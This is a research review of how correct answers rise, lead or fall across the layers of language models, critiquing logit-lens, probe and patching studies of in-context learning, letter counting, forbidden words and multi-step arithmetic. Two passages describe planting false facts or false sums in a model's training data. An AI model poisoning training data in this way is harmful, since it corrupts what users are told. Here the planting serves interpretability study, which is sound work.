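Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, created classification tasks that a model can't solve by recognising a familiar category. They ran sentences through a model, recorded each sentence's vector $h$ at a chosen layer, and picked a direction $w$ in the same vector space. They labelled a sentence 1 if $\langle w, h\rangle > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The prompt listed labelled sentences, and the model had to label a new one. This is in-context generalisation in the strict sense, because the model can learn the boundary only from the labelled examples.

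Most of the directions were principal components, which are ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Sentences differ most along the first component and very little along the 512th. Each component splits the sentences roughly in half, so guessing is right about half the time. Across eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose quickly with more demonstrations when the labels followed components 1, 2, 4 or 8. With components 32, 128 and 512, accuracy was much lower and improved more slowly, even with hundreds of demonstrations.

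Xiong and colleagues then measured how well the two classes separated in the final layer. As demonstrations accumulated, the classes moved apart on the easier tasks, a change they call untangling, but stayed mixed on the hard ones. Accuracy correlated at 0.83 with capacity, a measure of how easily a flat boundary separates the classes, and at −0.87 with the number of dimensions over which each class spreads.

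They did not track the logit or rank of the correct label, so its profile has to be inferred. If the classes are still mixed in the final layer, the unembedding can't reliably score the right label above the wrong one. The high correlations are partly expected, because the model computes its output from the final layer. The correlations also pool prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, and more demonstrations improved both accuracy and separation on the easier tasks.

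Xiong and colleagues gave the model's final-layer vectors to several simple learning algorithms. Some classified the sentences more accurately than the model did, so the model did not use all the information in its final layer. The model's answers most resembled those of an algorithm that compares each new sentence with the average of each class. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the model uses the demonstrations, not only from classes that never separate.

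### The answer rises but never leads

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tracked the correct move across layers in chess endgame puzzles, using prompts without demonstrations. A move such as "d5e4" (from square d5 to e4) takes several tokens, so she applied the plain lens at every layer and summed the log-probabilities of the correct move's tokens. She then averaged these sums over 20 puzzles.

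| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −47.59 | −21.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −48.26 | −17.64 |

The correct move becomes much more probable in both models, but they often still rank another move higher. In a separate test of the final output, on 200 puzzles with a short list of candidate moves, Llama ranked the correct move first 28.5% of the time and in the top three 57.5%. Qwen's figures were 24.5% and 55.5%.

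Most of this rise could come from recognising that letters and digits come next, rather than from knowledge of chess. If a move takes four tokens, guessing uniformly over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives a log-probability of about −47, so the first layer has essentially no information about the move. Picking at random among 30 legal moves would give each one a log-probability of −3.4, far above the final value for either model. Parfenova acknowledges that better prediction of move notation may explain part of the rise.

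Tracking a wrong but legal move on the same puzzles would help interpret the profile. If that move's log-probability rose as much as the correct move's, the profile would show that the model had recognised the format, but not that it could tell which move was better. The 20 puzzles were also not sorted by outcome, so the averages may include puzzles that the models solved.

### The answer rises too late

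In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step prompts without demonstrations, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. They found that models identify Lennon in the early layers and then look for his spouse in later ones.

They suggest that the second step can start too late, when the remaining layers don't hold the fact it needs. Each layer has its own weights, and a run passes through the layers once, in order. If the fact that Lennon married Ono is stored around layer 12 and "Lennon" only appears at layer 15, the model can't return to layer 12 to retrieve it. The same model might complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly, because the name is already in the prompt.

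If we track only "Ono", this failure could look as if the model had never learned the fact. To recognise the failure, we also need to see at which layer "Lennon" appears. Curth and colleagues' results on family stories fit the idea that a model can run out of layers before it reaches the answer, since the answer rose at later layers for longer chains in several larger models. But a late rise can accompany an error without causing it.

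A similar problem arises in long prompts, where models tend to use information in the middle less well. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on two retrieval tasks. In one, the model had to find the partner of a given string among 100 pairs of random strings. In the other, it had to answer a question from 30 documents, one of which held the answer. Both tasks depend on the prompt, but they test finding and copying information, not generalising a rule.

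Lu and colleagues trained a probe on each layer's vector at the last position to predict where in the prompt the relevant item was. For the random strings, the probe on at least one layer located the item almost perfectly, even when the model's answer was wrong. For the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers, wherever the relevant document was in the prompt. Lu and colleagues describe this as a model that knows but doesn't tell, although the probe identifies only which document is relevant, not the answer inside it.

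They also repeated the test with 35 to 50 documents and compared positions in the prompt. The model's answers tended to be less accurate for positions where the probe did best at a later layer (p < 0.00005). This is the best statistical evidence here linking later peaks to failure. However, each data point is a position, not a single run. The model might locate information in middle positions only at later layers and also struggle to use it for some shared reason, such as weak attention to that part of the prompt.

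Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the plain lens to track the correct answer token on the same kind of document task. He counted the layers between the token first reaching rank one and staying there. This gap was smallest when the relevant document came at the start or end of the prompt and largest when it was in the middle. In long prompts, the token first reached rank one at about the same depth wherever the document was, but took many more layers to settle there when the document was in the middle.

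The answer was slow to become stable, but not especially slow to appear. This measure can be calculated only for runs that end with the right answer, so long gaps indicate difficult successes. Accuracy was also lowest for documents in the middle, so the runs left in their average may be the easier ones. The true effect of position could therefore be larger than the plot shows.

### The answer leads and then loses

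*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested letter counting in language models with 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", without demonstrations. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, scored close to the 33% expected by chance. Qwen and Gemma almost always answered "1", while Llama gave the three answers about equally often.

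The models still contained the information needed for the right answer. At the last token of the word, probes recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. Less of this information reached the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy there was below 80% at every layer.

Datta and colleagues then applied the plain lens to about 100 wrong runs. At each point in the network, they subtracted the probability of the correct token from the probability of the token the model finally gave. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to this gap.

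| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, second-to-last layer | 4 | almost none |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

They conclude that models often compute the correct count but that late components then suppress it in favour of a simple heuristic. The larger and instruction-tuned models they tested showed a similar pattern.

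The lens results support only part of this conclusion. Because all of these runs end in a wrong answer, the gap must be positive at the last layer. If neither digit has much probability in the middle layers, the gap is near zero there and has to grow by the last layer. An increase alone therefore doesn't show that the correct count was ahead earlier, which would require a negative gap before the last layers. The evidence for an earlier correct answer comes mainly from the probes, which did best at the word and not where the model makes its prediction.

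Comparing these runs with correct ones would not solve the problem, because Qwen almost always answers "1", so nearly all of its correct answers are for words that contain the letter once. The comparison would mostly be between words with one occurrence and words with two or three. The same late components probably promote "1" in the correct runs too, where it is the right answer.

A clearer case of overtaking comes from adding an irrelevant sentence to a question. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts such as "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". The model answers "French" when asked only about the film, but "Japanese" when the sentence about Honda comes first. The second answer apparently combines the type of answer the question calls for (a language) with the country suggested by the irrelevant sentence (Japan). Cheng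 and colleagues call this class-based misgeneralisation. They checked 500 candidate answers that the extra sentence had introduced, and 71% combined the right type of answer with a feature of that sentence.

This is an in-context failure, though the prompt demonstrates no rule. The model generalises from something it should ignore.

Cheng and colleagues sorted 2,000 runs of Llama-3 8B into two groups of 1,000, according to whether the model's top answer was based on the question or on the irrelevant sentence. Both kinds of answer were in the model's top three in every run. Words for the type of answer, such as "languages", ranked high in the early layers, and specific answers rose around the middle of the 32 layers. In the runs where the top answer was based on the irrelevant sentence, as in the Honda example, the answer based on the question had the higher logit at first but was overtaken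 by layer 24. In one run, "languages" and "English" alternated as the top token in the whole vocabulary from layer 20 to 23. "English" then led from layer 24 until the last layer's MLP block put "Japanese" first.

Stopping the last position from attending to the irrelevant sentence in layers 17 and 24 lowered the average probability of the answer based on that sentence from 25.5% to 13.1%, and raised that of the answer based on the question from 8.6% to 14.8%. This reversed the outcome in slightly less than half of the runs (465 of 1,000). Doing the same in two random layers had a much smaller effect, so layers 17 and 24 matter.

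The answer that loses here is the one the model already favours when it sees only the question, and it isn't always correct. Llama-3 answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly without an extra sentence. When Cheng and colleagues added one, 38.3% of the answers changed, but accuracy fell only to 43.1%. The profile therefore shows the model abandoning its original answer, which may have been wrong.

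In the runs of Jiao and colleagues, the true rule kept its lead on average. Separating the runs with right answers from those with wrong answers could show whether the rule lost its lead when the answer was wrong.

Miyashita (2026), in *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over 𝔽₂*, also uses the phrase "late-layer collapse", but for a fall in the accuracy of a trained projection that turns a model's internal states into strings of bits. The projection tests relations such as whether an eagle is a bird, and involves no logit or rank of an answer. The test set has 15 pairs of concepts, so each pair is worth 6.7 percentage points. Miyashita reports a drop of more than 10 points in 7 of 10 conditions, but his results table shows only four, and in three of those the drop is two pairs.

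### A late fall in successful runs

Success can look like collapse when the task is to avoid a word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions without using the obvious one-word answer, such as completing "The capital of France is" without writing "Paris". This counts as in-context learning from an instruction, with no demonstrations. When the model gave its most probable answer, it used the forbidden word on 624 of 2,500 prompts.

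The prompts it failed on were not a random sample. Without the ban, the forbidden word had an average probability of 0.80 on these prompts and 0.39 on the others. A simple comparison would therefore mix the effect of the ban with how obvious the word was in the first place. Rana avoided this by sorting the prompts into five groups according to the word's probability without the ban, and comparing successes with failures inside each group. These are the results for the group where that probability was at least 0.8:

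| | Successes (465) | Failures (438) |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability of the word without the ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final probability of the word with the ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Contribution of the last MLP block to its logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Contribution of the last attention block to its logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Under the plain lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 21 of 28, then rose in both successful and failed runs. In failed runs it kept rising to the end, while in successful runs it peaked around layer 25 and then fell. As in off-by-one addition, a late fall is part of how the model gets the task right.

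Rana also shows why researchers need to examine successes as well as failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. The instruction made the forbidden word more probable than it was without the ban in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, which makes this increase a more useful sign of failure.

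Rana sorted the runs by whether the forbidden word appeared, so the final probabilities with the ban had to differ. The more informative results are the similar starting points without the ban and the layers at which the profiles separate when the ban is present.

### Matching right and wrong runs

Rana's grouping addresses one general weakness of comparing runs by outcome, which is that right and wrong runs also differ in other ways. The wrong runs usually contain harder questions. If models fail on obscure capitals and also compute them slowly, a late rise will correlate with errors even if it doesn't cause them.

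The correct answers may also differ in how common they are between right and wrong runs. Gupta and colleagues found that early layers tend to favour frequent tokens. If the right runs mostly have answers like "Paris" and the wrong ones have answers like "Nouakchott", the correct answer will probably rank higher in the right runs from the first layers, before the model has used the question.

A third problem is that right and wrong runs may differ in confidence. A run that ends with a probability of 0.95 for its top token must have a steeper profile somewhere than one that ends at 0.4, whether or not that token is correct. If right runs are more confident on average, part of the difference between the curves will reflect confidence rather than correctness. All these differences can help predict errors, but they make it harder to explain why an error happened.

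A good way to match the runs in few-shot prompting is to keep the query about Peru and change which correct demonstrations come before it, or their order. If some versions of the prompt lead to "Lima" and others to "Quito", we can compare their profiles while the fact, the answer token and its frequency stay the same. We should also track "Quito" in both groups, to see whether the logit of "Lima" falls or just rises less than that of "Quito". For queries that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, the next best option is to pair different queries with equally common answers and similar difficulty.

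None of the studies in this section compares the correct answer's rank between right and wrong answers to the same task. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal come close, using multiple-choice questions without demonstrations. They group the four options by final rank and plot each group's average rank at every layer. But the curve for the top-ranked option combines questions the model got right with ones it got wrong.

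*Interpretability without actionability* selects the layer at which the ranks of hazard words differ most between detected and missed cases, relative to their spread. As with the hard decision layer, some layer will always show the largest difference, even if the groups differ only by chance. Choosing the layer on half of the cases and measuring the difference on the other half would avoid this problem.

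The variable we match on also matters. Rana used a probability measured without the ban, which the outcome of the banned run could not affect. Matching on final confidence is riskier, because the process that produces an error may also lower the model's confidence. If we compare only runs with equal confidence, we may remove part of the effect we were trying to find.

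## Models trained on tasks whose solution is known

Goddard and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch so they would know which rules the models had seen. This approach also helps researchers check what a layer-wise profile means, because they can usually write down a procedure that solves a task they designed.

### Early and late rises

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the logit, probability and rank of the correct answer through models that succeed at an in-context task and models that fail. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on texts about invented families. The texts stated facts in both directions, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", and included symmetric relations such as friendship. The test prompts introduced new people but relied on rules from training. After "A is the father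 of B. B is the son of", the model had to continue with A's name.

A model trained on 2,000 families got almost none of these prompts right. One trained on 10,000 families got 95% right for relations such as father and son, and 97% for symmetric ones. Averages over 1,800 prompts gave these profiles:

| | 2,000 families | 10,000 or 20,000 families |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank of the answer | worse than about 125 until layer 8, better up to layer 10, then sharply worse | improves sharply from about layer 5 and ends close to 1 |
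| Mean probability of the answer | peaks at about 15%, then falls | approaches 100% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that successful generalisation is associated with an early, stable signal, and failed generalisation with a late, unstable signal that degrades near the output.

The failing profile looks like late-layer collapse, but the correct name's average probability was at most 15%, so it can't have been the top prediction on most prompts. Its mean logit rose quickly after layer 8, so other tokens probably overtook it. The 15% still shows that the model had used information from the prompt. Every first name was one of 100 made-up tokens, so a model that predicted only that a first name came next would give the correct one a probability of about 1%.

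The successful models may not have learned what "son" means. In prompts of this form the answer is always the other name, so a model could succeed by repeating whichever name the second sentence hasn't used yet. Two-layer models reached about 85% and one-layer models about 10%, which fits a two-layer copying mechanism like the induction head. A prompt such as "A is the father of B. B is the father of" would help test this, because the right continuation is anyone but A.

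The failing model had also learned the relations. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, models trained on 2,000 families correctly answered more than 95% of questions about reverse facts that their training text had implied but never stated. They failed only when the people were new. The early rise therefore indicates that a model can handle unfamiliar names, but it doesn't show what procedure the model uses.

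### Several procedures, one answer

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) designed a task based on finite groups, which are finite sets with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set and obeys a few rules. For example, the hours on a three-hour clock form a group with elements 0, 1 and 2, where 2 + 2 = 1. Symbols are reassigned to the elements at random for each prompt, so this fact might appear as "kk = d" in one prompt and "pp = b" in the next. A prompt lists up to 200 such facts, and the model has to complete the next one. Since a symbol has no fixed meaning across prompts, the model can't store answers in the symbols' embeddings.

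A four-layer transformer learned the task almost perfectly, though larger groups required more facts in the prompt. Copying explains part of this, since with 200 facts, the answer to about 90% of queries had already appeared in the prompt. Todd and colleagues therefore removed the queried fact and its mirror image ("ba" for "ab"), and accuracy remained nearly perfect. The model also solved eight-element groups that they had left out of training. It failed on operations that follow no rules, as expected if it infers answers from the rules of groups.

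The model uses three mechanisms besides plain copying. In commutative copying, it uses "ab = c" to answer "ba =". In identity recognition, it finds the element that leaves others unchanged, like 0 in clock arithmetic. If the prompt contains "dc = c", then d is the identity and the answer to "dp =" must be p. In closure-based cancellation, the model identifies which symbols belong to the same group and eliminates answers already taken. In a group of k, d and p, the facts "kk = d" and "kd = p" leave only k as the answer to "kp =", because combining k with each element must give a different result.

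Todd and colleagues tested which procedures the model had mastered using prompts that contain the facts each procedure needs but not those for copying. With 50 facts per prompt, accuracy was 98% for commutative copying, 99% for identity recognition and 97% for cancellation. It was only 60% on prompts that required chaining several facts through associativity, the rule that (ab)c equals a(bc).

They also wrote a program for each procedure and tested it on random prompts where copying was impossible. Averaged over prompt lengths, identity recognition could solve 28.7% of these prompts, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. The total, 84.7%, is close to the model's accuracy of 87.3%. However, the model did not necessarily use a procedure just because that procedure could solve the prompt. The model often failed on the associativity prompts, so the unexplained part of its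 accuracy is probably larger than the 2.6-point difference.

There is causal evidence for copying. Patching the output of a single attention head from a prompt that contained a copyable answer into a prompt that didn't raised the answer's probability by 0.91 on average, while patching any other head raised it by at most 0.08. When the prompt contained both the true statement "kc = f" and the false statement "kc = j", the head promoted f and j alike.

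A prompt that contains both "dp = p" and "dc = c" lets the model answer "dp =" by copying or by recognising that d is the identity element. The symbol p could rise to rank 1 either way, so its rank profile alone may not show which method the model used. Todd and colleagues could separate the two only because they controlled which facts the prompt contained.

### A token's role and the correct answer

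Probes raise a related ambiguity, and Li and Webb (2026) found a way to resolve it in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained 12-layer transformers on patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt shows one complete example, which follows either ABA or ABB, and then the first two tokens of another. The correct answer to the query "x y" is x after an ABA example and y after an ABB example.

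In the probe test, the query always consisted of the same two tokens, x and y, in either order. Li and Webb trained a probe at the last position, on ABA prompts only, to predict whether x is the correct answer. Under ABA, x is correct exactly when it comes first, so the probe could have learned to detect either that x comes first (its role in the pattern) or that x is the answer. ABA prompts can't distinguish the two. Li and Webb then tested the same probe on ABB prompts, where x is correct when it comes second. On these prompts, a probe that detects the role gets every case wrong, while one that detects the answer gets every case right. The table averages this test with the reverse one, trained on ABB and tested on ABA.

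| Layer | Probe follows the role | Probe follows the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 to 11 | 0% | 100% |

Li and Webb conclude that early layers represent a token's abstract role and later layers represent the answer. The early-layer result is weaker than it looks, because the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of the query's second token, and with only two possible tokens, this is enough to tell which came first. The switch at layers 5 to 7 is stronger evidence. The answer depends on both the order of the tokens and the rule, so a probe that works under both rules must be reading something the model has computed from the two.

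They also tested whether the model uses an internal representation of the rule. The third token of the example decides whether the pattern is ABA or ABB. At that position, they removed the average state for one rule and added the average state for the other, in every layer $\ell$ at once:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - \bar h_\ell^{\,\mathrm{ABA}} + \bar h_\ell^{\,\mathrm{ABB}}$$

The tokens in the prompt stay the same. A prompt counts as flipped if the model now gives the answer that ABB requires, and the flip rate is the share of flipped prompts.

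The flip rate distinguished models with similar accuracy. In one experiment, Li and Webb reserved some tokens for role A and others for role B throughout training. When they reserved every token, the model could infer the rule from the third token's identity by learning which tokens belong to which role, instead of comparing positions. These models were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was close to 0%, compared with 98% when no token was reserved. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the reserved tokens at test time, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with larger vocabularies still passed, even when every token had been reserved.

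More varied training generally produced higher flip rates. Training on two rules gave a flip rate of 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the 100-token vocabulary, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95%. Even a network without attention reached 100%, which suggests that the data mattered more than the architecture.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

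*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* identifies a model's procedure from its complete output distribution. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence of states and predicts the next one. Each sequence comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Training uses a fixed number of chains.

There are two good ways to do this. A generalising predictor counts which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and so works on any chain. A memorising predictor uses the sequence to recognise which of the training chains produced it, then looks up that chain's stored probabilities. The study also includes a cruder version of each that ignores the order of the states and counts only how often each occurs. It compares the transformer's distribution $\hat\pi_\theta$ with each predictor's distribution $\hat\pi$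 by

$$D = \tfrac12\,\big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta)\big\rangle_{\text{training chains}} + \tfrac12\,\big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta)\big\rangle_{\text{new chains}}$$

and takes the closest predictor as the best description of what the transformer does. The second term is essential, because a memorising model can predict familiar chains very well.

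The transformer memorised the training chains when there were few of them, and failed on new ones. When there were many, it switched abruptly to the generalising procedure. At intermediate numbers, it generalised for a while, then went back to memorising as training continued, so its predictions improved on the training chains and got worse on new ones.

The memorising transformer in the study worked in three stages, gathering evidence, pooling it, and then using it on the query. The generalising transformer relied on an induction head. An orderly sequence of stages across the layers therefore does not prove generalisation, although the study shows that a three-stage circuit could also generalise under some designs.

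### Random tokens in pretrained models

The models discussed so far were trained for the tasks they were given. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives similar tasks to Pythia models, which were trained on ordinary text. It builds the prompts from randomly chosen tokens, so the training text is very unlikely to contain the answers.

In the simplest task, a random sequence appears twice and the model has to complete the second copy. With sequences of ten tokens, every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored at least 98.6%. Accuracy fell when the sequences contained rarer tokens, which would not happen if the models used a procedure that treated all symbols alike. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between accuracy and a token's index in the vocabulary was −0.76, and higher indices usually mean rarer tokens.

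Another task comes closer to requiring the model to infer a rule. Each demonstration lists four random tokens and then repeats the one at a fixed position, and the model has to do the same with a new list. The answer is in the prompt, but the prompt doesn't state which position to copy. Pythia-12B was right 90% of the time when the rule was "repeat the last token" and 78% when it was "repeat the first". For the second and third positions, accuracy was 22% and 30%, about the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random.

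Niu and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the residual stream carries the answer. They decompose the unembedding into perpendicular directions $v_i$, of which Pythia-12B has 5,120. With $x$ as the final layer's vector, the logit of a token $a$ is then

$$z(a) = \sum_i U_{a,i}\, s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ and $U_{a,i}$ says how far that direction favours token $a$. They score each direction at many points in training and count the directions that score above 0.2. The count rose until about 20,000 training steps and then declined to a stable level. It did so on all six of their tasks, even though accuracy developed very differently from task to task. They interpret this as the model first giving the answer more room and then using a smaller, more specialised part of the residual stream.

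The score's formula is $v_i \cdot x$, which doesn't contain the answer token and so has the same value for the correct answer and every rival. It measures how much of the vector lies along a direction, but not whether that direction helps the correct answer. Including the factor $U_{a,i}\,s_i$ and subtracting the same product for a rival would fix this. The analysis also can't show where in the model the answer forms, because it uses only the last layer.

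### Wrong answers stored in the weights

Training, like demonstrations, can produce a late fall. When researchers put the wrong answers in the training data themselves, they know exactly which ones the model has learned. The two experiments below involve no in-context learning.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with false sums in which every digit was wrong. The model eventually reproduced the false sums almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly. Du and colleagues then applied the plain lens to the problems with memorised false sums and checked how often the first digit of each answer ranked first.

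| | First digit of the true sum | First digit of the memorised sum |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | about 50% | about 10% |
| Layer 3 (last) | about 0% | about 100% |

They conclude that the model still computes the true sum and then overrides it with the memorised one. If so, this is an example of late-layer collapse whose cause is known.

A simpler explanation for the 50% is that the layer only adds the thousands digits. The first digit of the sum is the total of those two digits, plus 1 if the remaining digits carry over. With these numbers they carry over about half the time, so adding only the thousands digits would give the right first digit on about half of the problems. Splitting the results by whether the problem has a carry would show how much of the sum the model had computed by layer 2.

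Better evidence for their account is that the model learned to add before it memorised false answers. About 4,000 steps into training, it gave the true sum for nearly all of the falsely labelled problems, although it had never seen those sums. It began to memorise the false answers about 1,000 steps later.

In a second task, an eight-layer model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which it could work out by finding Adam's mentor (Drew) and then Drew's crush (Helen). When the training label was false, the model did not need the mentor's name, since it could have memorised the false answer together with the question. Yet when Du and colleagues removed from the residual stream the directions that a probe used to read the mentor's name, the probability of the memorised false answer dropped substantially, most of all after removal at layer 2. The model was therefore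 partly using a correct intermediate result to retrieve a wrong final answer, so a profile in which "Drew" appears at the expected layer would not guarantee that the model answers "Helen".

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, planted errors in pretrained Qwen2.5 models by continuing their training on texts about 52 facts. In a chosen share of the texts, the fact was false. The fastest animal, for example, became the tiger instead of the cheetah. They tracked the logit of the correct answer minus that of the false one with the plain lens, and averaged over the questions. These are the values in the last layers:

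| Share of false texts | Mean logit difference, correct minus false |
|---|---|
| 10% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | about −7.3 |

A difference of −7.3 means that the false answer is about 1,500 times as probable as the correct one. Churina and colleagues call the reversal late-layer collapse and locate the damage in roughly the last third of the layers.

That location is uncertain because the correct answer's clear advantage in the model that saw mostly true texts was also measured in the late layers. If the plain lens shows little difference between the two answers before that in either model, the late split marks the depth at which answers become readable, and training may have changed the model earlier. Individual questions varied a lot. In a question about a zebra and an okapi, the false answer overtook the correct one at layer 9. In the question about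 the fastest animal, the cheetah led until layer 26 and then lost, a real reversal that an average could easily hide.

Churina and colleagues replaced the state at the last position with the state from a model without the false training. This patching restored the correct answer in at most 56.8% of cases and worked best in late layers. It doesn't establish which layers are damaged, because a later replacement leaves fewer retrained layers to change the outcome, which favours late layers wherever the damage lies.

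### Intermediate results in the right order

A task with several steps gives more to check than its final answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that doesn't write out its working. Instead it processes six extra vectors between the question and the answer, having learned from a version of itself that did write out the steps. The prompts contain no demonstrations. The task starts with $s_1 = x_1$ and then repeats

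$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

so each result is the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. A model that works step by step should represent 13 before it represents 16.

With the plain lens, the intermediate result was readable at all six extra positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and patched in states from the original run. Patching the marker just before the extra positions, or the first two of those positions, restored the right answer. Patching later positions did not, although the intermediate result was still readable there. The last input instead reached the answer position directly.

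With three steps, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, up to 31, only the last one or two did. It would be easy to conclude that the model was guessing, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Multiplying any number by 25 and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, depending only on whether the number was even or odd. Every multiplier that shares a factor with 50 erases some information in this way, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers do. If $u = 20/49$ is the chance that a step erases nothing, the average number of steps after the last erasing one is, for a long chain,

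$$\frac{u}{1-u} \approx 0.69$$

The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model can do well without most of the earlier results. A prime such as 41 shares no factor with any multiplier, so no step erases information about earlier results. When Liang and Pan used primes in place of 50, accuracy fell sharply and the intermediate results were no longer readable.

Liang and Pan treat committing to a result unusually early as a sign of a shortcut, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' models an early rise was associated with success. These observations are compatible because the right time for an answer to appear depends on what the model has to compute first. Completing "B is the son of" takes one lookup, so the name can appear early. If 16 led before 13 was readable anywhere, it would be natural to suspect a shortcut, provided the lens could have detected the 13.

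### Signs of a learned computation

A smooth rise to rank 1 is consistent with many procedures, so it is more useful to look for something a shortcut would not produce.

An intermediate result is good evidence that a model follows a procedure if the result appears before the answer and changing it changes the answer as the procedure predicts. Order alone is weaker evidence, since the memorising transformer also worked in stages. Researchers also need to know which intermediate results the task requires. If they didn't know the arithmetic of remainders, the missing steps in Liang and Pan's longer chains would look like a failure.

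Success with unseen symbols rules out a shortcut, such as a stored association between particular tokens and answers, only if that shortcut would fail on the new prompts. Exchanging the roles of reserved tokens makes stored associations fail, but changing the family names doesn't rule out a shortcut as long as repeating the other name still gives the correct answer.

The third sign is that the answer changes with the rule while the query stays the same. Li and Webb's probe test and flip rate both depend on this, as does the comparison of ordinary and off-by-one addition, where the two answers swapped places only under the false rule. Because each token is right under one rule and wrong under the other, a constant bias in the lens toward one of them can't produce the result.

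All three signs can be tested in large pretrained models with made-up words, prompts that teach opposite rules, and patching. The mechanisms and layer numbers from small models are less likely to carry over. Li and Webb's transformers developed attention heads that identify a token's role, like those found earlier in large language models, but applied the rule to the query differently. Model size also changed how the models reached the solution. On a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a two-layer model already had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task. The 12-layer model solved the task much sooner, with a flip rate of 0%, and needed about 6.5 times as much training before its flip rate rose. Very small models may therefore skip a shortcut that larger ones learn first. A pretrained model, which learns from many kinds of text at once, may still rely on shortcuts for some tasks when training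 ends.

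## The lens checked against probes and interventions

Whether an answer is present in a state, readable from it, and used by the model are three separate questions. An answer is present if a simple decoder can recover it, readable if the model's own output matrix gives it a high logit, and used if the final prediction depends on it. If the logit lens ranks "Lima" first after layer 20 of the capitals prompt, the answer is readable at that layer, but this does not by itself show that the final prediction depends on it.

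The word "simple" matters in the first definition because the prompt already determines the answer. A decoder that encoded enough geography could get "Lima" from the embedding of "Peru" before the model had computed anything.

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a layer's hidden state contains the answer, the lens to test whether the unembedding can read it out, and an intervention such as patching or ablation to test whether the model uses it. A linear probe computes $Wh_\ell + b$ with weights trained on labelled examples, while the lens replaces $W$ with the fixed unembedding. The probe can therefore find answers in directions that the unembedding ignores, which is why classes can be separable many layers before the lens shows the right label.

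Neither the lens nor a probe shows that the model uses the information in a state, because neither changes the model's computation. Interventions show this, but they don't identify what the state contains. If we replace the state at "Peru" after layer 1 with the corresponding state from a prompt about Chile, the model will probably answer "Santiago", even though the replacement state holds little more than the name of a country.

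| Result | Present? | Readable? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the answer on new inputs | yes, unless the probe solves the task itself | unknown | unknown |
| The lens ranks the answer first, and follows it when the query changes | yes | yes | unknown |
| Swapping the state swaps the answer | unknown, since the state may hold only an ingredient | unknown | yes |

### Sums that a probe finds first

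In simple addition without demonstrations, probes can identify the correct answer several layers before the lens ranks it first. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied Llama-3 8B Instruct, which adds numbers of up to six digits with 97% accuracy. Yan trained probes at the last position to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. Their accuracy was near chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was almost 100% from layer 19. The lens did not rank the correct sum first until between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

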